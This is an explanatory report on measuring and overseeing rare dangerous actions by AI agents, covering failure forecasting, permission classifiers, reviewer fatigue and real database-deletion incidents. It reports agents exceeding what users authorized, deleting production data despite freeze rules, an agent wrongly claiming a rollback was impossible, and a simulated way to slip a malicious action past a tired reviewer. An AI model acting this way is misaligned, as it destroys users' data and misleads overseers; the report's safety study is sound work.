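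*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions put to a language model. A model that refuses a harmful request usually still has some small probability, p, of complying if asked again. The method converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and uses the ten highest-scoring queries in a test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line when the score is plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

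Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 4,400. Extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 160 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 22 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore turn up no harmful answers even though the model would probably give one in a larger deployment.

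The main experiment covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

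A second experiment, closer to agents' behavior, varied the instructions given to a model and measured how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

They did not test what happens when deployment queries differ from test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail even when both sets of queries come from the same source. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models.

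One cause of such errors is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. The line fitted to the test set then describes only the other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a median factor of 3.3. The method still depends on having the rare kinds of input in the training set, so it can't help forecast failures on kinds that nobody has collected.

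### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

In importance sampling, the tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each failure less weight. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in a million attempts and the altered model writes it once in ten. Each appearance then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If the reply appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimated failure rate is 50/100,000 divided by 500, or one in a million.

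Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered five small open-weight models by adjusting their internal activations to make them less likely to refuse. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so it can't confirm accuracy for much rarer failures.

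The same study shows why trying each request once is a poor test. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once in their most predictable setting. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

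Importance sampling can go wrong without visible signs. If 90% of a model's harmful replies take a form that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about ten times too low, and repeated runs will agree. Occasionally one of these replies appears, and its large weight makes the estimate jump. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and treats it as a central difficulty in designing the altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead, concentrating on partly written replies that look likely to end in the rare event.

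Researchers have checked methods against much rarer events only in very simple settings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often tiny models would produce a particular word or word fragment, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion random inputs and gave each method about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which extrapolates from the model's internal activations without having to find a failure. Both beat ordinary sampling.

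The ranking depends on how heavily the comparison weights overestimates and underestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest events, while the activation method tended to overestimate. They added a splitting method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. Splitting generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The activation method did best when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to err high. A company that wants to limit disasters might therefore choose the activation method, even though it is generally less accurate when both kinds of error count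 equally.

Any of these methods would be harder to use on an agent. It is easy to check whether a single word appears, but whether a delete command is a disaster depends on what the folder contains and on dozens of earlier steps. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs and interaction with the world.

### Near misses as warnings

A near miss is a dangerous action that something stopped in time. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from training jobs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can count them sooner.

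They also allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous actions got through. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, 100 real catches imply about 20 misses. With the interval of 9% to 30%, there could be from 10 to 42. This estimate assumes that the missed actions resemble the test cases, and it requires someone to separate real catches from false alarms. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in 100,000 and the classifier blocks eight of them plus 0.4% of the harmless ones, only eight of about 408 blocks are real catches.

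Companies testing self-driving cars in California report the miles driven and the number of disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. In their study of AI reliability, Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 disengagements at four companies. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling slightly under a standard model that treats events as independent, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for more variation than that model predicts. A run of fewer near misses may therefore be due to chance.

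*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, argues that incidents per unit of use appear to be declining, but that the largest possible loss per incident appears to be rising because people use AI for more consequential work. Insurers have little evidence about how often losses will occur. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses reports of past software outages to judge how severe a loss might be, but does not treat any of those reports as direct evidence of how often agents will cause one.

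### What breaks every estimate

**New versions.** An agent that takes 100,000 actions a month would need 30 months to complete three million, and its developer would probably replace the model several times before then. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, and Anthropic had added new block rules by version 2.1.257. Pan and colleagues and READY both call for retesting after such changes. A good record with earlier versions helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its past products. If all ten products met a standard and there is no other information, the estimated chance that the next one fails it is still 1 in 12.

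A failure rate describes a system in a particular setting. An agent that has not failed in a test environment may behave differently when it has access to live data, and no general formula converts the failure rate in testing into the rate with live data.

A one-in-a-million failure is rare only if inputs arrive by chance, because an attacker who finds the input that causes it can send that input every time.

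A rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good roughly estimates the chance that an agent's next action will fail in a way reviewers have not yet seen. If reviewers examine 100,000 actions and find 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, that chance is about 12 in 100,000. But the rule does not indicate how severe the new failure would be.

Pass rates depend on most of the same assumptions, but a company can measure its pass rate again within days of an update, while it can't repeat a test of three million actions after every update.

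### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a public test of forecasts on real agents. A developer could use the first 100,000 actions of a new version to forecast how often it will make severe errors over the next 100 million, publish the forecast, and later compare it with the actual rate. If such forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten across several versions, supporters of averages could no longer claim that nobody can check a limit on rare severe errors in advance. If the forecasts were consistently too low, as they were for the toxic prompts, numerical limits on very rare events would have little practical value before deployment.

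Companies could measure rare failures by pooling their records. If 300 companies each ran an agent for 100,000 actions a month, they would log 30 million actions monthly. If there were no severe failures in a month, that would be enough to put the severe failure rate below one in ten million. They wouldn't have to judge every action, because somebody usually notices a deleted database, though a data leak might go unnoticed for a long time. The records would need to include the number of actions of each type, the version of the model and its tools, the near misses, and the size of each loss.

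Security testers could also publish results for each scenario and use their runs to test a wider variety of scenarios. If they ran 3,000 different scenarios once each and no attack succeeded, they could put the success rate for attacks of that kind below 0.1%. Running the same 72 scenarios 100 times each would take more than twice as many attempts and could still leave the upper bound on the success rate at 4%, because repeats of the same scenario may be correlated.

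## Whether reviewers catch the rare dangerous action

A company that can't measure rare failures in advance depends on reviewers to stop each one as it comes up. The invented example of 100,000 actions a month assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the actions they check. In tests, the share caught has ranged from about 5%, for people who had already answered 50 or more prompts, to about 98%, for a strict automated filter looking for data leaks.

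### Why people miss rare targets

People searching for something, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 experiment that drew attention to it. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did.

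Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, seven were found by all six radiologists and each of the other eight by at least one.

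Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that working with real patients should have made the radiologists more careful. An experiment that varied only rarity would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of dangerous actions when those actions are rarer, which partly cancels the benefit of a safer agent. If engineers made an agent's dangerous actions ten times rarer and reviewers' miss rate rose from 12% to 30% as a result, the number of dangerous actions getting through would fall by a factor of four instead of ten. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

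### Few errors, many misses

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets made people demand more evidence before reporting one, but it had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other items.

A simple model shows why someone might do that. Suppose a reviewer rates how dangerous each action looks and blocks any action rated above a cutoff. The ratings are normally distributed, and dangerous actions rate two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. The cutoff that produces the fewest errors depends on how common dangerous actions are.

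| Cutoff chosen to minimize errors when | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Error rate if 1 in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of actions are dangerous | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 is dangerous | 90% | 0.05% | 0.95% |

With the second cutoff, the reviewer misses nine in ten dangerous actions but makes far fewer errors overall. Approving everything unread would do almost as well, with an error rate of 1%. A company that judged reviewers by their average accuracy would therefore reward them for approving nearly everything. If a miss counted 99 times as much as a false alarm, the first cutoff would have the lowest weighted error rate, even when only one action in 100 was dangerous.

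The size of the effect in real reviewers is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, but smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and an agent's dangerous actions may be much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with rarer targets. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

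Studies differ on why people miss rare targets, and their explanations suggest different remedies. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often answered too quickly and caught the mistake if they could correct their last response. A delay of a few seconds between approving a command and running it might give reviewers time to catch such slips. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses in a study of 60 people to wandering attention. A delay would help less with those misses.

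*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to help people find more rare targets through seven changes to a search task, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only change that worked was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether each answer was right, but this also raised false alarms. A company could imitate it by planting fake commands that look dangerous, which would also measure how many of them its reviewers catch.

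Feedback can have the opposite effect, though. Caruso and colleagues compared experiments and found a larger shift in those where people learned after every trial whether they were right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A developer who approves hundreds of commands without any trouble gets similar feedback.

Telling reviewers which mistakes matter most may not be enough either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but a target's frequency influenced them more than its value.

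Reading a permission prompt differs from searching an image. The prompt shows one command, and the danger may lie in something the screen doesn't show, such as who else uses the folder. The closer comparison may be alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a gate with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. If another 100 actions were dangerous and the gate caught them all, only about one alarm in 100 would be real, so reviewers would still be looking for a rare target.

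### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published a more direct test in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

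The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of them. The totals Anthropic gives are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their decisions had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding one of these testers behind the classifier would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw just a few escalated commands, and expected them to be dangerous, might do better than someone who had been clicking through routine ones.

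Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers blocked so few overall, because they approved about 83% even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so unless the study assigned its position at random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

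The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk. An engineer whose own database was about to be deleted might read the prompt more carefully, and would know things about the system that a hired tester couldn't. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

The test also measured only how often dangerous commands were blocked, so a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in these sessions. It was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that the classifier would become the default for many users. The test's design is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but a different set of dangerous commands could have produced quite different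 figures for both the testers and the classifier.

Doing better than these testers is also a low standard. In the invented example, the agent makes four irreversible errors a month, and the company's limit on the chance of at least one getting through is 1%. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the errors would let through about 3.5 on average, and the chance of at least one would be 97%. A classifier that caught 89% would let through 0.44 on average, and the chance would still be 36%.

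### Plans get more scrutiny than prompts

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. But the difference suggests that people engage more with one decision about a whole task than with dozens about its parts.

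Approving a plan has its own weakness because the agent may do something the plan doesn't mention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The branch deletion described earlier could easily have followed from a plan that said only "remove stale branches".

Many users bypass at least some prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. The broad rules are more worrying, since 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

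*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) cites the published roadmap of OpenClaw, another agent system, where its developers also acknowledge that users switch to unattended mode once prompts arrive faster than they can read them. The paper examines a compromise in which the software stops asking about a kind of action after ten approvals without a problem. After ten clean results, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%, at 95% confidence. In addition, those results come from actions taken with a reviewer watching, but the company needs to know how often the action will fail without one.

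A rule requiring review can overstate how much review takes place. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every irreversible action, but a quarter of its sessions run with permission prompts turned off. Even if reviewers caught 80% of the errors they saw, they would catch only 60% overall. Reducing the number of prompts may do more good than insisting on them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

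### Fewer interruptions, more misses

Anthropic launched a classifier in March 2026 that was meant to spare people most of those prompts. Its slower second stage reviews only the actions that a fast filter flags, so it can clear a false alarm but can't catch a dangerous action that the filter allowed.

| Test set | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
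| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" is Anthropic's term for an agent that is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The test included only 52 such actions, so the rise from 6.6% to 17% is about five or six extra misses. But misses also roughly tripled on the 1,000 synthetic leaks, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in the small sample.

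The second stage greatly reduces total errors but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the filter alone would make about 850 errors, and the two stages together would make about 40. But the average number of dangerous actions that got through would rise from 0.066 to 0.17. A company watching its overall error rate would see a twentyfold improvement while its risk of a serious accident rose by a factor of 2.6.

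The answer is less clear when misses and false alarms are weighted by cost. The second stage prevents about 7,800 false alarms for each extra miss it causes. If a false alarm costs ten cents, because the agent only has to try another route, the second stage is worth using if the average miss costs less than about $780. If only one action in a million is dangerous, that threshold rises to about $78,000. Whether to use the second stage therefore depends on how often agents attempt dangerous actions, which Anthropic hasn't published.

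The second stage still has a good practical justification. Claude Code hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the filter alone, false alarms would reach that limit after about 235 ordinary actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. People would then go back to answering prompts or turn the whole system off.

A company could use the strict filter alone for irreversible actions and both stages for everything else. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, that would add about seven false alarms per 10,000 actions, compared with 810 if it used the strict filter alone for every action. The true number would probably be higher than seven, since a harmless deletion looks more suspicious than a harmless web search, but it would still be small.

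In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. It also tested a version that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

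Later changes to the classifier did reduce misses on one kind of test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these rates aren't estimates for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

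### Serious harm in flagged sessions

None of these miss rates accounts for severity. Anthropic graded severity when it compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model score sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, for how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database would count as level 7 out of 10. Harm of at least that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which people approved actions manually and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier.

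This measure suits a limit on severe outcomes better than any miss rate does, because it counts only severe outcomes. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose there were a million sessions of each kind, with 63 serious incidents in each million. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the others, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither kind of session was safer. That could happen if, for example, blocked attempts made a session more likely to be flagged.

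Users also chose their own mode. People who leave an agent running for hours may give it riskier jobs than people who watch every step, which would make the comparison understate the classifier's benefit. Or people may keep manual approval for their most sensitive systems, which would make the comparison overstate it. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the number of serious incidents per session or per million actions, counted in a random sample from each mode.

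### When the request is ambiguous

Ji and colleagues got a far worse result from the same classifier. In April 2026 they sent 128 requests to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking it to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request had a definite correct answer, but the agent could easily do more than the user asked. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had nearly identical names.

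The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the request.

| How the agent tried to exceed the request | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An action that the classifier checked | 27 | 64 |
| A file edit inside the project, exempt from checking | 0 | 51 |

The miss rate was 81% overall and 70% for actions the classifier saw. The agent made the edits that were exempt from the classifier mostly because it couldn't find the usual command for a job and edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. It wasn't trying to evade the classifier. Leaving such edits for users to review later makes sense for source code but less sense for a file that controls a live system.

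Even without the exempt edits, 70% is far above the 17% that Anthropic reported. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because Anthropic's cases were accidents from ordinary work, while theirs deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. These cases were probably especially hard for the classifier because it doesn't see the results of the agent's commands, so it can't look up who owns a job. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference.

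Every unsafe action also counts equally in the 81% figure, whether it removes a line from a tracked file or restarts someone else's production service. On tasks that simulated high-impact systems, the classifier missed 75% of unsafe actions, compared with 88% on low-impact tasks, but it blocked 35% of safe actions, compared with 9%. Over all 128 tasks, the agent safely completed 32.8% with the classifier, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed without any permission checks.

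No people took this test, so it doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have done better. The owner of the jobs might well have, since they would recognize their own jobs. Anthropic's testers didn't have that advantage, and the dangerous commands in their test were obvious. There is still no data on how often the people responsible for a system catch an agent's plausible mistakes in it, which is the comparison that matters most for a company.

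Better information may help either kind of reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's classifier allowed because the user had requested exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. A system called CAPER first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report on what changed. For the database update, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and CAPER blocked the command. The sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command. The method can't show effects that depend on the outside world, such as what a recipient does with an email.

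### When escalating everything is less safe

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) uses a simulation to argue that sending more actions to a person to catch what a classifier misses makes matters worse past a certain point.

The study used 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult. Turan labeled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as actions to block. Turan also asked a language model to play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

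Disagreement of this kind makes a miss rate hard to interpret, because a reviewer can "miss" an action that another reasonable reviewer would allow. It is weaker evidence of how much real people would disagree, since three personas played by a model may differ either more or less than three engineers on the same team.

The result depends as much on the penalties for errors as on the labels. Turan set the penalty for a false alarm at 1, for allowing an action that needed approval at 5, and for allowing one that should have been blocked at 50. With a penalty of 50, escalating an action is better unless the chance that it should be blocked is below 2%. The automated guard could rarely put the chance that low on such difficult cases, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. A smaller penalty for the worst misses would have let the guard decide more cases alone.

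That calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. Turan then simulated one who tires. This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a given capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, that happens at the 65th action.

| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
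|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Each harmless action that the guard escalates leaves the reviewer with less attention for a later, dangerous one. An attacker could exploit this by placing many harmless actions before a malicious one. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attacker needed more than 100 harmless actions to have any chance.

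**The fatigue curve is an assumption, and the study had no human participants.** Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real reviewers. The finding that too much escalation does harm is unsurprising, because the model assumes that the reviewer gets worse with every action. The simulation shows that the effect could be large, but it doesn't establish the best escalation rate for any real team. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers.

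Anthropic's tester study offers a rough check with real people. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and a person catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 they review and 5% after that. If the person reviews all 200, they catch about 0.8 of the ten on average. If a classifier instead picks out 20 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones, the person catches about 1.4. Reviewing fewer actions works better here, but the person misses most of the dangerous ones either way.

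The advantage comes entirely from the classifier's choice of actions. If it picked 20 at random, only one would be dangerous on average, and the person would catch an average of 0.17. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation raised the share of bad actions caught by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but cautions that the gain may not hold at other settings. A company that wants to reduce human review therefore needs to know how well its classifier ranks dangerous actions, including the ambiguous ones, where Ji and colleagues found classification weakest.

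## What incidents show about where review was missing

A reviewer can catch only the dangerous actions that reach them. In most of the better-documented cases of agents destroying data, nobody is known to have looked at the command before it ran. These cases are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm, but they show which checks and barriers were missing when it happened.

### How often people are involved

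Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covered 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Of these calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. The company estimated that about 73% had a person in the loop and 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard.

These totals don't show how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls were among the roughly 270,000 with no person in the loop. If the two properties were unrelated, about 2,200 would be, but the totals are also consistent with all 8,000 or none. A company trying to limit severe harm would learn more from that number than from the overall 73%.

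A person "in the loop" may not have reviewed anything. When Claude classified the calls, it sometimes reported human involvement where Anthropic's manual checks found none. A record can contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though it can't see any review that customers do later in their own systems.

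Human involvement drops from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which suggests that people are less likely to see a destructive command that comes up as a detour in a long job. The drop doesn't show that the most dangerous actions get the least review, because complexity is different from severity. Anthropic's examples of simple and complex tasks are editing a line of code and writing a compiler, but an agent can write a compiler in its own folder without harming anyone, while one short command can delete a database.

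Experienced users of Claude Code also tend to watch the agent instead of approving each step. By the time they have used it 750 times, they approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that overseers need to be able to step in when it matters without approving every action. Monitoring works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but is little help when a single command does all the damage.

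### Instructions that nothing enforced

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But these were only instructions, and the agent still had write access to the live database.

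The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and reported that it had worked, in posts quoted by LatestLY. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that explicitly covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data would probably have stayed lost. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones to prevent such deletions "categorically".

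PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in a similar way on April 24, 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, that was doing a routine task in a test environment. When a credential didn't match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane says that Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules both prohibited such actions unless the user asked for them.

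Reports differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was an AWS key and that the agent then found and deleted the backups. The article is based on an interview with the head of a company that sells credential security. Both claims are almost certainly wrong. Crane and Railway both published the command, which went to Railway's own servers, and Railway (2026) confirms that the agent used a Railway token with access to the whole account. That one command deleted the volume and made its backups disappear from view.

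Crane and Railway still disagree about who is to blame for the token's broad access. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says that Railway offered no narrower kind. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single project did exist, but concedes that the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

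At first, Crane had only a three-month-old backup to restore. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters, and by April 27 it had recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But the recovery came too late to prevent disruption on the Saturday before, when people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent that day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

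It isn't clear whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, argues that PocketOS had switched off approval prompts, but this is a critic's inference. Even a prompt might not have prevented the deletion, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it held live data. But an attentive reviewer might have stopped at the word "volumeDelete", since nobody had asked for a deletion.

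Both agents also produced apologetic explanations when asked, which the press quoted widely. These explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model writes them afterwards, in answer to a question. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored. The commands the agents ran and the permissions they had are more reliable evidence.

### Commands that didn't look like deletions

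In July 2026, a developer lost a website's database through a command whose name suggests that it compares things. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself while it reworked some pages. Nobody had to confirm dangerous commands.

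The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command in the database tool Prisma. The command accepts the address of a "shadow database", a disposable copy that Prisma uses to work out how the real database should be structured. The agent entered the address of the live database instead. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation.

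All 22 tables were reset, and the site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It was a personal project, and the developer could restore or rebuild most of the content from partial backups and other sources. A rule that blocked commands containing "delete" or "reset" wouldn't have stopped this command. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to know what a shadow database was and recognize the address.

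OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted some users' personal files the same month. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model had tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer.

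One user, the investor Matt Shumer, said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Another user recovered everything important from backups. A third, the developer Bruno Lemos, said the model had cleared a live database by running destructive tests on it, a loss that the HOME mistake doesn't explain.

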